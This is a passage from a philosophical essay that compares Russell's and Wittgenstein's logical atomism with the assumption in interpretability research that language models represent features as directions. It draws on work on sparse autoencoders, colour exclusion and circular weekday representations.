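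The other way, which Russell attributed to Spinoza and Bradley, is to treat the relation as a property of the whole that the two things form. "Ann is taller than Ben" then means that the pair contains a difference in height. But the pair has no order, so it would contain the same difference if Ben were taller. To separate the two cases, we have to say who is taller than whom, which uses the original relation again.

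Some of Bradley's defenders answer that he would assign the property to the whole of reality and not to the pair. Lebens, following earlier work by Griffin, replies that a larger whole does not help, because reality includes both Ann and Ben whichever of them is taller. Giving reality the property of being such that Ann is taller than Ben uses the relation instead of replacing it. Russell added that "is part of" is asymmetrical too, so a monist needs at least one such relation to say that anything is part of the whole.

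Russell concluded that some asymmetrical relations must be ultimate, meaning that we cannot analyse them into anything else. This matters for mathematics because number, quantity, order, space and time all involve such relations. The conclusion is limited, since it allows that "taller than" depends on people's heights, provided that the order of the heights is not explained away as well.

### External relations

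Russell called a relation external if it implies no complexity in either of the things it relates. On this view, if one patch is to the left of another, neither patch needs a further feature to make this so, and we could not work out the arrangement from separate descriptions of the patches. The same relation can hold between many pairs of things, and each thing can stand in many relations.

Logical atomism needs external relations. Joachim held that simple things cannot stand in relations, because they have no complex nature to base a relation on. If he were right, simple things could never make up a world. Griffin reports that Russell met this problem in his early work, when he still accepted internal relations and was trying to relate simple elements such as points. His failure to solve it was the turning point in his break with idealism. Once he accepted external relations, he could hold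 that complex things consist of simple things in relation, and that analysis can separate the simple things without falsifying them.

But the argument from asymmetry shows only that some relations do not reduce to the properties of their terms. It doesn't show that every relation is external, or that any of the related things could exist alone. A relation can also be external and still be important. For example, which of two identical switches comes first in a circuit may determine what the circuit does, even though nothing inside either switch indicates its position.

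### What Bradley and the other monists may have meant

Russell wrote as though Bradley accepted internal relations and rejected external ones. Candlish argues that Bradley's considered view was that neither kind is real, and nor are the things they supposedly relate. Bradley was partly to blame for the confusion, because parts of *Appearance and Reality* seem to favour internal relations, and he clearly disowned them only in later, less widely read works. In 1911 he wrote that internal relations were "truer by far" than external ones but "not true in the end".

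In a 2007 book that Lebens discusses, Candlish also objects to how Russell set up the argument from asymmetry. Russell assumed that monists want to turn every statement about a relation into one that gives a property to a subject. But Bradley thought subject-property statements were defective too, since they separate the subject from its property, so he would have gained nothing from the translation.

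Lebens accepts Candlish's account of Bradley but denies that Russell misunderstood Bradley. In his 1907 attack, Russell credits Bradley with seeing that the axiom implies that there are no relations. He also says that, for a monist, even the final statement about the whole is not quite true. Lebens compares internal relations in Bradley's system to a ladder that we kick away after climbing. We first see that everything depends on everything else, and then that there are no separate things to stand in relations.

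The last step needs another premise, that nothing exists unless it is independent of everything else. Lebens calls this the independence of existents. Without it, mutual dependence would not show that there is only one thing. Lebens finds the premise in both Bradley and Russell, who described his own particulars as self-sufficient. The two philosophers disagreed about whether the world contains many independent things or only one.

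On Lebens's reading, the argument from asymmetry still counts against Bradley but does not refute him. Bradley would accept that "2 is greater than 1" is not wholly true. Russell can reply that any philosophy that ranks this statement below vague remarks about the Absolute has lost more than it has gained. Lebens admits that Russell may have gone too far in calling Bradley's position formally impossible. It is impossible only if some mathematical truths are completely true, which most people believe and Bradley denied.

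Jonathan Schaffer's correction, which Lebens also discusses, is about monism in general. In two papers from 2010, Schaffer distinguishes existence monism, the view that only the whole exists, from priority monism, the view that many things exist but all of them depend on the whole. A heart is real, but it would not remain a heart for long outside a body. Priority monists think of everything in the cosmos in roughly this way. They hold that dependent things exist too, so they reject the premise that Bradley and Russell shared.

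One of Schaffer's arguments for priority monism starts from causation. Suppose that everything has a causal history going back to the Big Bang, that causes fully determine their effects, and that a thing could not have had different causal powers. Then no two things could have varied independently. Schaffer adds that basic things with no parts in common should be able to vary independently. If so, the cosmos cannot have several separate basic parts, and the best candidate for a basic thing is the cosmos itself. The argument needs only one kind of relation that connects everything and limits how things can vary, so all other relations can be external.

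Schaffer believes most monists before Russell held the priority view, and that Russell and Moore therefore attacked the wrong doctrine. Lebens is not convinced. Joachim did write that the whole comes before its parts, but he also thought nothing he wrote was wholly true, so he could have regarded the priority of the whole as a step towards the truth that there are no parts. Lebens suspects nobody clearly stated priority monism before Schaffer did.

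Whoever is right about the history, most of Russell's arguments do not count against priority monism. Its supporters can accept that 2 + 2 = 4 is completely true, that a jury can reach a wrong verdict, that a part is distinct from the whole, and that things differ from one another.

Two of Russell's arguments still apply. One, the argument from asymmetry, shows that a priority monist cannot explain the order of the parts by appealing to a featureless whole. If the whole explains why Ann is taller than Ben, it must already have a structure in which their order matters. Priority monists can accept this, and they can hardly reject it, since their own claim that the whole "comes before" its parts relies on an asymmetrical relation.

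Russell and Moore's reply to the argument for the axiom also still holds. The fact that everything is related to everything else does not show that anything depends on the whole. Schaffer needs a further premise, such as his claim about causal powers, and we can reject it without denying that things affect one another. So Russell's arguments support the belief that there are many things with real relations between them, but they leave open whether the whole or its parts are more fundamental.

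### Three kinds of holism

Bradley and Joachim made claims about reality, meaning and explanation as parts of one philosophy, but these claims do not stand or fall together:

- Holism about what exists, or monism: only the whole is real, or the whole is prior to its parts.
- Semantic holism: an item's meaning depends at least partly on its relations to other meaningful items.
- Explanatory holism: we cannot work out how a system behaves by studying its parts separately.

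Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others. For example, a watchmaker may believe that a watch is nothing more than its gears and springs, and that these parts existed before the watch, but deny that anyone could predict how it keeps time by examining each part alone.

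## How far the feature assumption matches logical atomism

Researchers who look for features in networks seldom state their assumption exactly. One of the clearest statements of it comes from a critic, Lewis Smith, who was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates several claims that researchers tend to make together.

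### Four claims about features

At full strength, the feature assumption consists of four claims:

- Directions: a network represents many of its features by directions.
- Computation: everything the network computes, it computes by operating on such directions.
- Single meaning: each direction stands for one thing, which a person can identify without studying the rest of the network.
- Complete list: a long enough list of features describes the whole model.

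In the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, directions represent at least some features. In the strong form, as Smith words it, directions represent all features or the vast majority of them, so the network does little except operate on directions. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each of these directions has a single meaning. Smith argues that these two claims together imply that a complete list of features is possible.

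Smith calls directions "atoms" and reserves the word "feature" for whatever a direction stands for. He took "atom" from dictionary learning, the branch of machine learning that includes sparse autoencoders, so the word alone does not connect his subject with Russell's. But he says in a footnote that the picture he criticises strongly resembles the logical atomism of Russell and the *Tractatus*.

Either of these claims could be true without the other. Suppose a network repeats some internal procedure and counts the repetitions along one direction. That direction has a definite function but corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so we could not tell what it does without understanding the procedure. The claim about computation could therefore be true of a network even if we could not interpret many of its directions in isolation. The reverse is also possible, since a network might store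 an understandable property along a curve rather than a direction.

The claim about directions has two parts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where a network embeds features linearly in its activations, from linear accessibility, where a linear calculation can recover them. The three arrows in a plane show the difference. When two features are active, the activation determines their strengths, but dot products give the wrong values. A neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum, so it could not recover those strengths correctly in one step. Evidence that a network stores features as directions is therefore not by itself evidence that it computes with them one direction at a time.

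### How widely researchers held the strong form

Smith conceded that many researchers probably had more nuanced views than the strong feature hypothesis. He found it mainly in their plans and methods.

In their work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues suggested making a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. This plan fails if the network can do something dangerous that no feature on the list represents.

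Researchers also scored latents by whether someone could explain the passages that activated them. This method works only if a latent's meaning is visible in the input. A latent that counted repetitions would get a poor score however important it was.

Smith's other evidence concerns the size of the list. Anthropic's researchers speculated that Claude 3 Sonnet might have orders of magnitude more features than their SAE had found, partly because a model can recall facts for which nobody has found a feature. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) mentions in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own latents, and that a larger SAE might supply many of the missing ones. Smith objects that a fact without a known feature implies an undiscovered feature only if a network must have a direction for everything it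 knows. Some of its knowledge might be spread through its operations, with no separate item to find.

The scoring method is weak evidence of what researchers believed, because it takes few resources and they could use it as a first check without believing that it catches everything. The plan to check every feature is better evidence, because it can guarantee safety only if the list of features is complete. Smith compares the situation to economics, where people who know that humans are not fully rational still rely on theories that assume they are.

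Smith accepted that the weak form had considerable support. For example, when researchers amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began talking obsessively about the bridge. But Smith warned against treating such cases as typical of everything a network does. A method that looks for directions will find the features that have directions, so its successes are weak evidence of how much it misses.

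Making the list longer does not solve this problem. Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, pointed out that a large enough SAE could learn one latent for each example in its data, which would let it rebuild every activation without explaining any of them. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story about Funes, a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name. Funes does not see that a number system is useful because it generates every number from a few digits and a rule, which his names cannot do.

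SAEs can still be useful despite this, as Smith said. To find one example of worrying behaviour, a researcher needs the relevant feature to have a direction, but not every feature. Only a guarantee that a model contains nothing worrying requires something like the strong form.

In a later review of his own post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong in the title. He now thought one objection had always been fatal to versions in which each feature has a single meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This objection works against anyone who offers the feature as the whole explanation of understanding, but not against someone who says only that the feature is one step in a process. Smith found it more defensible to claim that directions are a network's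 main internal format, without claiming that each has a clear meaning, though he doubted even this weaker claim.

Smith also reported that the strong view, once widespread, had become much less common, and that people now valued SAEs more for exploration and debugging than for finding a model's true variables. This is one researcher's impression, and he had argued for the change. Researchers are still looking for basic units, however. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) compares neurons and features as candidates, and Williams and colleagues describe the idea that features are the fundamental components of networks as a core working assumption of the field.

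### The closest atomist claims

The claim about directions is closest to plurality, the claim that there are many separate things. Russell thought the evidence for plurality was empirical, and the evidence for directions is also empirical. Both claims are modest and leave open how separate the things are.

The claim about computation resembles the thesis in *Principia Mathematica* that every other truth follows from a complete set of atomic ones. In both, everything else depends on items of one basic kind. But Russell needed only logic to derive the other truths, and logic is the same whatever the facts are. Deriving one layer's features from the previous layer's requires the network's weights, which differ between networks.

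Single meaning combines fixed meaning with Russell's view that we learn the meanings of basic words one at a time. Someone could accept that a direction always has the same meaning but deny that we could discover that meaning by looking at the direction alone, as with the direction that counts repetitions.

The complete list corresponds to Wittgenstein's unique analysis and to Russell's fully analysed language. Some researchers define features so that the list has a natural end. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines features as fundamental units that we cannot disentangle into simpler factors. This definition is close to the atomist claim that atoms are simple, and it assumes that such units exist.

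Any list of a model's features raises the problem that led Russell to accept general facts. Even if we checked every feature on the list and found each one harmless, we could not conclude that the model has no harmful features unless we also knew that the list was complete. We cannot learn this from the entries themselves. We also have reason to doubt that the list is complete, because even very large sparse autoencoders lose some of the information in a model's activations.

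None of the four claims matches the other two parts of atomism, independence and relations. It is hard to see, though, how we could read each feature in isolation if features were not at least roughly independent. As for relations, the standard formula combines features by addition, so their order makes no difference to the sum.

### Differences between features and logical atoms

Researchers find features by experiment, while Russell reached his atoms by logical analysis, though he judged an analysis partly by its consequences and left it to observation to discover what the particulars are. The two approaches differ more in their aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Russell, he used analysis to replace a vague statement with a more precise one, and did not expect it to uncover what a speaker has in mind. The claim that a network has a direction for French text,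 by contrast, is about what is already inside the network, and an experiment could show that it is false.

Relying on experiment also means giving up Wittgenstein's argument that statements need simple objects to have a definite sense. That requirement doesn't apply to a network, which is trained to produce good outputs and may do so using representations that overlap or have no final parts. Logic therefore doesn't guarantee that analyzing a network will end in simple features. This removes one possible reason to believe the strong form, though its claims may still resemble those of atomism.

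Another difference is that a feature can be active at any strength, while an atomic fact either exists or does not. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, notes that older theories of word meaning treated each possible part of a meaning as either present or absent. If the vector for "king" is partly made of a feature for "royal", we have to ask how much of that feature it contains, and it is unclear what half as much would mean.

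Russell's atomism can accommodate degrees, because he could count each exact shade or height as a separate quality. Degrees cause more trouble for the *Tractatus*, which holds that elementary propositions are independent of each other. A feature's strength cannot be both 0.4 and 0.8, so a statement that it is 0.4 rules out a statement that it is 0.8. Wittgenstein gave up the independence of elementary propositions because of incompatibilities like this one. A defender of features could say instead that the strengths of different features can vary independently, but that is a weaker claim than the one in the *Tractatus*.

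Features also resemble qualities more than facts. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it may be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when we know which proposition the system represents, we don't know whether it is a goal, a belief or a supposition. Some latents may stand for whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, but Chalmers thinks there can't be a latent for every proposition. Others may not stand for concepts at all. A latent for sycophancy is active when the model flatters people, which a model could do without having the concept of sycophancy.

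Much of the comparison holds despite this difference, because Russell counted qualities among his atoms. We can read the output of an SAE as a set of atomic propositions about one activation, such as "this is French" and "this concerns a bridge". But the output has no equivalent of a relational proposition such as "a is to the left of b".

The claim that a list of features could be complete is harder to defend. Russell held that facts cannot be named, only asserted, denied or considered. If he was right, even a perfect list of names would not state any facts. An atomist would therefore expect a complete description of a network to include how its features combine. Williams and colleagues consider it an open question how models build representations of facts from representations of objects and properties.

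The last difference is that a network is a causal system, not a language. One sentence follows from another by logic, while one activation causes the next through physical steps in a computer. This difference matters less for claims about meaning, because a representation in a network has content, and we can ask whether that content is simple and whether it stays the same, as we can with a word.

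This difference matters more for claims about computation. Williams and colleagues describe a mechanistic explanation as an account of how organised causal interactions among parts produce a phenomenon. Such an account has to include what the parts do and how they are arranged. Russell could say what the facts are and leave their causes to the sciences, but someone who wants to explain a network has to say what causes its behaviour. This difference weakens the comparison more than any other, because the strong feature hypothesis is supposed to cover the whole computation.

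### Parts of a pattern and parts of a meaning

Grindrod separates two views about meaning that "atomism" can suggest. On the first, the meanings of most words are built from more basic meanings. The meaning of "king", for instance, might consist of "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed a theory of this kind in 1963. SAEs seem to support this view, because an SAE rebuilds the activation for a word by adding up latents, many of which we can interpret.

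The second view is atomism as Fodor and Ernest Lepore defined it in 1992. It holds that each meaningful unit could have its meaning even if the others meant nothing. On this view, "king" may have no parts.

Fodor had changed his mind about building meanings from parts. One reason was that philosophers had found few successful definitions beyond "bachelor" and "vixen". Another was that words like "red" are hard to break into parts. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, the other part must be enough to distinguish red from the other colours. But then that part already picks out a colour, so "coloured" adds nothing.

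The two views can also differ in the opposite way. If every word's meaning drew on every basic meaning, word meanings would have parts but might still depend on one another in the way holists believe.

Grindrod uses an example to argue that SAE latents need not be parts of what a word means, even if adding them together reproduces the activation for that word. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips of equal width, many strips would be identical, so we could use the same strip to rebuild several different words. Those words would share only the shapes that a certain font and layout put in a certain place, and we would learn nothing about what they mean.

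The logical atomists were familiar with this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Wittgenstein illustrates it with the word "Battle". For Wittgenstein, the word's meaning is complex because we can replace talk of a battle with talk of what various people did. The word also contains the letters of "Bat", but this does not make its meaning complex, because the meaning of "Battle" does not depend on the meaning of "Bat".

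Grindrod's example shows that parts that rebuild a pattern need not be parts of its meaning, but it does not show that latents are like paper strips. Unlike a strip, a latent often responds to something people can identify, and amplifying it can change what a model writes about. Grindrod accepts that the first difference favours building meanings from features, so he also looked at what particular latents respond to.

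He chose the word "growing" from the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where Ishmael finds himself "growing grim about the mouth". In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, only four latents were noticeably active on this word. The strongest by far responded to "grow" and its other forms. The other three responded to the ending "-ing", to words connected with the first person and the passage of time, and to verbs used with parts of the body. So one latent carried most of the meaning of "growing" without dividing it into anything more basic.

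Grindrod also sampled 25 latents at random from five layers of a newer model, Gemma 2 2B. Some of their labels referred to salt, air conditioning systems and a keyword used in computer code. These do not look like basic meanings from which a language could build its others. He concluded that SAEs produce something more like a flat dictionary, whose entries have no stated connection with one another. Such a dictionary is closer to atomism in Fodor and Lepore's sense.

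One word and 25 machine-written labels are not much evidence, and Grindrod picked the word, "growing", because it was an unusually clean case. But he meant this choice to favour the view that features are parts of word meanings, so the view's poor result is significant.

Russell thought that analysis could break down the meanings of most expressions, and that each of the basic words left at the end had its meaning independently of the others. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) traces the second idea from Russell to later philosophers of language, for whom "dog" refers to dogs whether or not "horse" refers to horses. The strong feature hypothesis similarly holds that activations divide into features and that each feature has a meaning of its own. Grindrod's findings are a reason not to treat dividing an activation into features as analysing a word's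 meaning, but they leave open whether each feature has its meaning independently of the rest.

### Russell's atomism or the *Tractatus*

The strong feature hypothesis resembles the atomism of the *Tractatus* more than Russell's. It mainly adds to the weak form the claims that all features have directions and that a finished list of features would describe the whole model. Wittgenstein claimed that every proposition has one final analysis. Russell hoped for something similar but came to think his method did not need it.

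The main exception is the claim that we can read each feature in isolation, which is Russell's idea. Wittgenstein held that a name has meaning only in the context of a proposition, so he would not have expected anyone to learn what a name means by examining it alone. Researchers also treat features more like Russell's atoms, since he was willing to count qualities as atoms and to let observation decide what the particulars are.

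The strong form has less support than either philosopher's theory would have given it. Interpretability researchers can point to thousands of plausible features, but they have no argument that a network contains nothing else comparable to Wittgenstein's argument that simple objects must exist, which he made without being able to name one. The weak form, together with the practical use of SAEs, is therefore easier to defend. It is close to Russell's eventual position that analysis is worth doing even if the parts it finds have parts of their own.

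## Whether features are independent of one another

Reading features one at a time is safe only if they are at least roughly independent. Wittgenstein gave up the independence of elementary propositions because of ordinary examples, such as two colours excluding each other, and language models contain similar ones.

### Four senses of independence

Two features can be independent in at least four ways:

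- Logical: every combination of the two is possible.
- Statistical: learning that one is present does not change the probability that the other is.
- Geometric: their directions are at right angles.
- Causal: we can change one in the network without changing the other or what the other does.

The features "is in French" and "mentions Paris" are logically independent, because a text can have either one, both or neither. They are statistically dependent if French text mentions Paris more often than other text does. Their directions may or may not be at right angles, since their logical relationship does not determine how a network stores them.

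Features can have perpendicular directions and still depend on one another. A network could use perpendicular directions for "this point is red" and "this point is blue", although the two cannot both be true. It could also use them for French and Paris, which tend to occur together.

Statistically independent features need not have perpendicular directions. Three arrows in a plane can be 120 degrees apart even if the features they represent occur independently. But statistical independence usually does imply logical independence. If two statistically independent features are each present on some inputs and absent on others, then all four combinations of presence and absence have a probability above zero, so all four must be possible. Zero correlation is a weaker condition and does not imply logical independence.

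Features with perpendicular directions can still interact causally. Adding one direction to an activation doesn't change the activation's component along the other at that layer, but a later layer may respond to the pair differently than to either alone. A researcher can also add the directions for "red" and "blue" to the same activation, because vector addition works whether or not the result makes sense.

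### Colours that exclude each other

Suppose "this point is red" and "this point is blue" are about the same point in someone's visual field at the same moment, and each colour word stands for an exact shade. The two statements cannot both be true, yet neither seems to have parts that could contradict the other. If they are elementary, the *Tractatus* is wrong that elementary statements are logically independent. Otherwise, further analysis must show that they contradict each other.

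Wittgenstein expected statements about colour to be analysed further. He wrote in the *Tractatus* that the logical structure of colour rules out two colours in one place, and he sketched how the same conflict appears in physics. A particle cannot have two velocities at once, so it cannot be in two places at once, which means that particles in different places at the same time must be different particles.

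Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, objected in a 1923 review that this only moves the problem. Even if colours come down to the motion of particles, we still have to explain why a particle cannot be in two places at once, and that seems to follow from the nature of space, time and matter, not from logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Wittgenstein, he had already seen the difficulty. He wrote in a notebook in August 1916 that the particle case looks more like a logical impossibility than the colour case does, because we would simply call particles in two places different, but he was relying on someone to finish the analysis.

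In *Some Remarks on Logical Form* (1929), Wittgenstein stopped relying on the assumption that elementary propositions are independent of one another. His argument concerns properties that come in degrees, such as length, pitch and brightness. For example, if the temperature outside is eighty degrees, it cannot also be ninety. He had once thought that a statement of degree listed smaller amounts and then added "and nothing else", as we might say that a pocket contains a penny, a shilling, two keys and nothing else.

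Brightness shows why this fails. Let E(b) mean that a thing E has one unit of brightness. On the old view, a statement that E has two units should break down into

E(2b) = E(b) & E(b)

But saying the same thing twice adds nothing, so the right-hand side means only that E has one unit. We could try to tell the units apart:

E(2b) = E(b′) & E(b″)

If we name two units of brightness b′ and b″, we can ask which of them a thing with only one unit has. This question is absurd, because units of brightness are not separate objects like coins. We could instead leave the units unnamed and say only that a thing E has exactly two of them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that this still treats brightness as a collection of particles.

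Wittgenstein concluded that statements of degree cannot be analysed further, so numbers must appear in atomic propositions themselves. Atomic propositions can therefore exclude one another. He distinguished this exclusion from contradiction. A truth table for two propositions normally has four rows, one for each combination of true and false, and a contradiction is false in every row. For the propositions that a point is red and that the same point is blue, he thought the table should omit the row in which both are true.

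He compared the case to two people and one chair. "Brown now sits in this chair" and "Jones now sits in this chair" each put someone in a place that has room for only one person. He argued that ordinary notation is defective because it lets us join the two statements with "and" as though the result described a possibility. A perfect notation would have rules against this, but nobody could write them until the analysis was complete.

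### From single propositions to a ruler

Wittgenstein disowned the paper and gave a talk on infinity instead. By the end of the year he had a better explanation. In the *Tractatus* he had compared a proposition to a ruler laid against reality. Lugg (2025), in *Wittgenstein on Colour, 1916–1950*, quotes notes of a conversation on 25 December 1929 in which Wittgenstein corrects this to "a system of propositions is laid against reality like a ruler".

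When we hold a ruler against a stick, we apply all its marks at once. If the stick is 12 cm long, we don't need another measurement to find out that it is not 13 cm long. In the same way, someone who says that a point is blue has applied the whole colour scale to it, and so knows that it is not red, green or yellow. "The point is blue" and "the point is red" exclude each other because they are different readings on one scale, so we no longer need a special rule to remove the truth-table row where both are true.

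In the new comparison, we apply propositions in groups, so Wittgenstein had to give up a central part of the *Tractatus*. He soon wrote that the concept of an elementary proposition "now loses all of its earlier significance".

Lugg doubts the usual story that colour exclusion led Wittgenstein to abandon the *Tractatus*. Wittgenstein had already written there that every speck in the visual field has a "colour space" around it. He had also trained as an engineer and knew that mass and velocity come in degrees, so Lugg finds it hard to believe that two crude analyses of brightness changed his mind. Lugg thinks broader changes in Wittgenstein's philosophy came first. But he agrees on the point relevant here, that Wittgenstein had to give up the independence of elementary propositions.

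The retreat was also limited, because readings on different scales can still vary independently, even though readings on the same scale exclude each other. A patch's colour, for example, need not depend on its position.

The ruler analogy solves only part of the colour problem. Wittgenstein thought that we can speak of a reddish yellow but not of a reddish green. The rule that each point has only one colour does not explain this, because reddish yellow is itself one colour. He represented these relations with an octahedron that has red, yellow, green and blue around the middle and black and white at the two ends. Red is next to yellow and opposite green. To know which mixtures we can call reddish, we therefore need to know how the whole colour space is arranged.

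The linear representation hypothesis is closer to Wittgenstein's 1929 view than to the *Tractatus*. Each direction is like a ruler that gives one reading for each activation, and different directions can still be independent. A harder case is a set of values, such as the days of the week, where we might expect each value to have its own direction.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models place the days of the week around a circle. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, the ideal position of day number α is

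(cos(360° × α/7), sin(360° × α/7))

The days are then about 51 degrees apart, and Sunday is next to Monday.

This arrangement suits sums that wrap around. To find the day four days after Saturday, we add 4 to Saturday's number, 5, and get 9. Subtracting a full week leaves 2 (9 is 2 modulo 7), which is Wednesday. On the circle, Saturday is at 257 degrees, and moving four steps adds 206 degrees. The total, 463 degrees, is the same position as 103 degrees, where Wednesday is.

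The first coordinate doesn't identify the day by itself, because Saturday is at (−0.22, −0.97) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). The axes are at right angles, and the coordinates have zero correlation across the seven days, but they are not statistically independent. If the first is −0.22, the second can only be 0.97 or −0.97.

The circle also excludes combinations, as Wittgenstein wanted a good notation to do. If we add the arrows for Monday and Thursday, the result points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and is less than half as long as either arrow. No point on the circle means "both Monday and Thursday". With seven perpendicular directions, by contrast, we could add the two days and still read off both. (A model can of course process a sentence that mentions both days, since it computes an activation for each token.)

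We might still suspect that the circle is just two ordinary features drawn on one diagram. Engels and colleagues offer a definition to settle this. We may rotate and shift the axes of a feature however we like, and then divide its coordinates into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of axes makes the parts statistically independent, so that

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

or if some choice ensures that a and b are never active together. If no choice achieves either, the feature is irreducible. Their example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of a place. Their example of parts that are never active together is a set of dog breeds, each with its own axis.

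Seven evenly spaced points on a circle are irreducible. If the two coordinates were independent, every value of one would occur with every value of the other, and the points would form a rectangular grid. Seven is prime, so the grid would be a single row, but a straight line meets a circle at no more than two points. If the coordinates were never active together, all the points would lie on two perpendicular lines, which together meet a circle at no more than four points.

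Some circular arrangements are reducible. Four seasons spaced equally around a circle would be, because we could turn the axes so that summer and winter lay at opposite ends of one axis and spring and autumn at opposite ends of the other. No season would then use both axes, so we could describe the circle as two one-dimensional features.

Real activations are too messy to meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured reducibility as a matter of degree. One measure is how much information one coordinate gives about the other, under the rotation that minimizes this information. Another is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line.

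The researchers searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although each latent has only one direction. An SAE could rebuild a circle from two directions and their opposites, but it would often need two latents at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It is therefore likely to learn many latents that point to different parts of the circle. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes.

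The researchers ranked 1,000 groups of latents from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by a score that combined the two measures. The groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. When the researchers combined the measures differently, the months fell to 105th. Someone who read the latents for the days one at a time could label each one correctly and still miss the order that connects them.

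### Whether models use the circle

A model might have a circle in its activations without using it to answer questions. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 addition problems about days and 10 of 144 about months. Engels and colleagues therefore experimented on two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

The prompts had the form "Two days from Monday is" and paired every starting day with every number of days from one to seven. A similar set covered the months. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly, while Llama answered 29 and 143. Both models did very badly on the same kind of sum written as plain modular arithmetic, without days or months.

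The researchers then changed the starting day inside the model. They took the activations at that day's token, kept the five directions in which those activations varied most, and fitted a linear map from these directions to the ideal circle. In a prompt about Saturday, for instance, they could then move the point on the circle to Monday's position. They set the rest of the activation to its average across all prompts, so that no other trace of Saturday could affect the answer. If the model used the circle, its answer to "four days from Saturday" should now be Friday, which is four days from Monday.

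They tried every alternative starting point for every prompt, which came to 294 changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They measured the effect by subtracting the model's score for the new answer from its score for the original one, so a negative result means the new answer scored higher. In early layers, changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new starting day, and usually more than replacing all five main directions. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies information about the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

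The researchers repeated the weekday experiment with the plane they had found by grouping SAE latents. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference in scores was −2.01 for this plane, compared with −2.58 for the circle they had fitted directly. When they used the layer-8 versions at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, but the fitted circle gave 0.03, so on average neither answer was ahead. The SAE plane may therefore be less specific to one layer.

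In another test, the researchers moved the activation to positions that no real day occupies, trying 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre. The results suggest that Mistral uses the angle to determine the starting day.

If so, the two coordinates are not causally independent. Suppose we raise the first coordinate to 1 and leave the second alone. Saturday moves from (−0.22, −0.97) to (1, −0.97), and the nearest day by angle is now Sunday. Tuesday moves from (0.62, 0.78) to (1, 0.78), and the nearest day is still Tuesday. We therefore cannot say what the first coordinate does without knowing the second.

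The circle also has meaningful positions between the days. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. This suggests that the circle does more than store seven unrelated labels.

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that every feature has a single direction of its own. They tell us less about how the models do the sum. Setting everything else to its average shows that the circle is enough to carry the starting day, but in normal use the model may also use other copies of that information. The experiments also don't show how common such features are. Engels and colleagues did not know why they had found so few that people could interpret. Their method may have missed features with more than two dimensions, or there may not be many to find.

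### Counting characters along a curve

A model can represent a quantity with many ordered values along a curve that does not close into a circle. Such a curve, or a surface with the same role, is called a feature manifold. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one in its study of how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text.

The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it must compute the length of the current line. If the lines are 50 characters wide and the current line has 44, the word "elephant" will not fit. The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters in the line so far along a curve in only a few dimensions. Individual latents are active over different stretches of the curve, much as some cells in an animal's brain are active when the animal is in a certain place.

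The model then compares the current count with the width of the line. Attention heads, the transformer components that move information between tokens, make this comparison by twisting one curve relative to the other in a way that reveals how much space is left. Finally, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate the words that fit from the words that don't.

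The mechanism therefore relies only partly on independence. The remaining space and the length of the next word have separate directions, which makes them easy to compare. But the character counts do not have separate directions, and the mechanism depends on their order along the curve.

### Features that tend to occur together

Most features that depend on each other are only correlated, like French text and mentions of Paris, but correlation can still affect how a network stores them. Elhage and colleagues found that in their toy models, features that often occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occurred together could get opposite directions.

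If A and B point in opposite directions and only A is active, B's reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. If both are active at the same strength, they cancel and the network loses both. Opposite directions are therefore harmless if the two features are never active together, but cause serious losses if they usually are. The angle between two directions can reflect how often the features occur together in the training data, as well as what they mean.

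The standard sparse autoencoder does not account for such patterns. Its sparsity penalty has one term for each latent and none for pairs of latents, so it treats Monday and Tuesday the same as Monday and French. The penalty can also create dependence between latents that was not in the network.

Suppose a network stores two features, A and B, in perpendicular directions, each at strength 1 when present, and the two occur independently. If an SAE has one latent for each feature, the latents' total strength is 2 whenever A and B occur together. A third latent that points halfway between them could rebuild the same activation alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty increases with total strength, so training favours an SAE with separate latents for "A without B", "B without A" and "both".

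This SAE would rebuild every activation perfectly, but its latent for A would be inactive whenever B was present. The three latents would exclude one another, as red and blue do, even though A and B are independent. So we cannot infer from the behaviour of latents alone that the network's own features exclude each other. To establish that, we need experiments on the network, such as those on the weekday circle.

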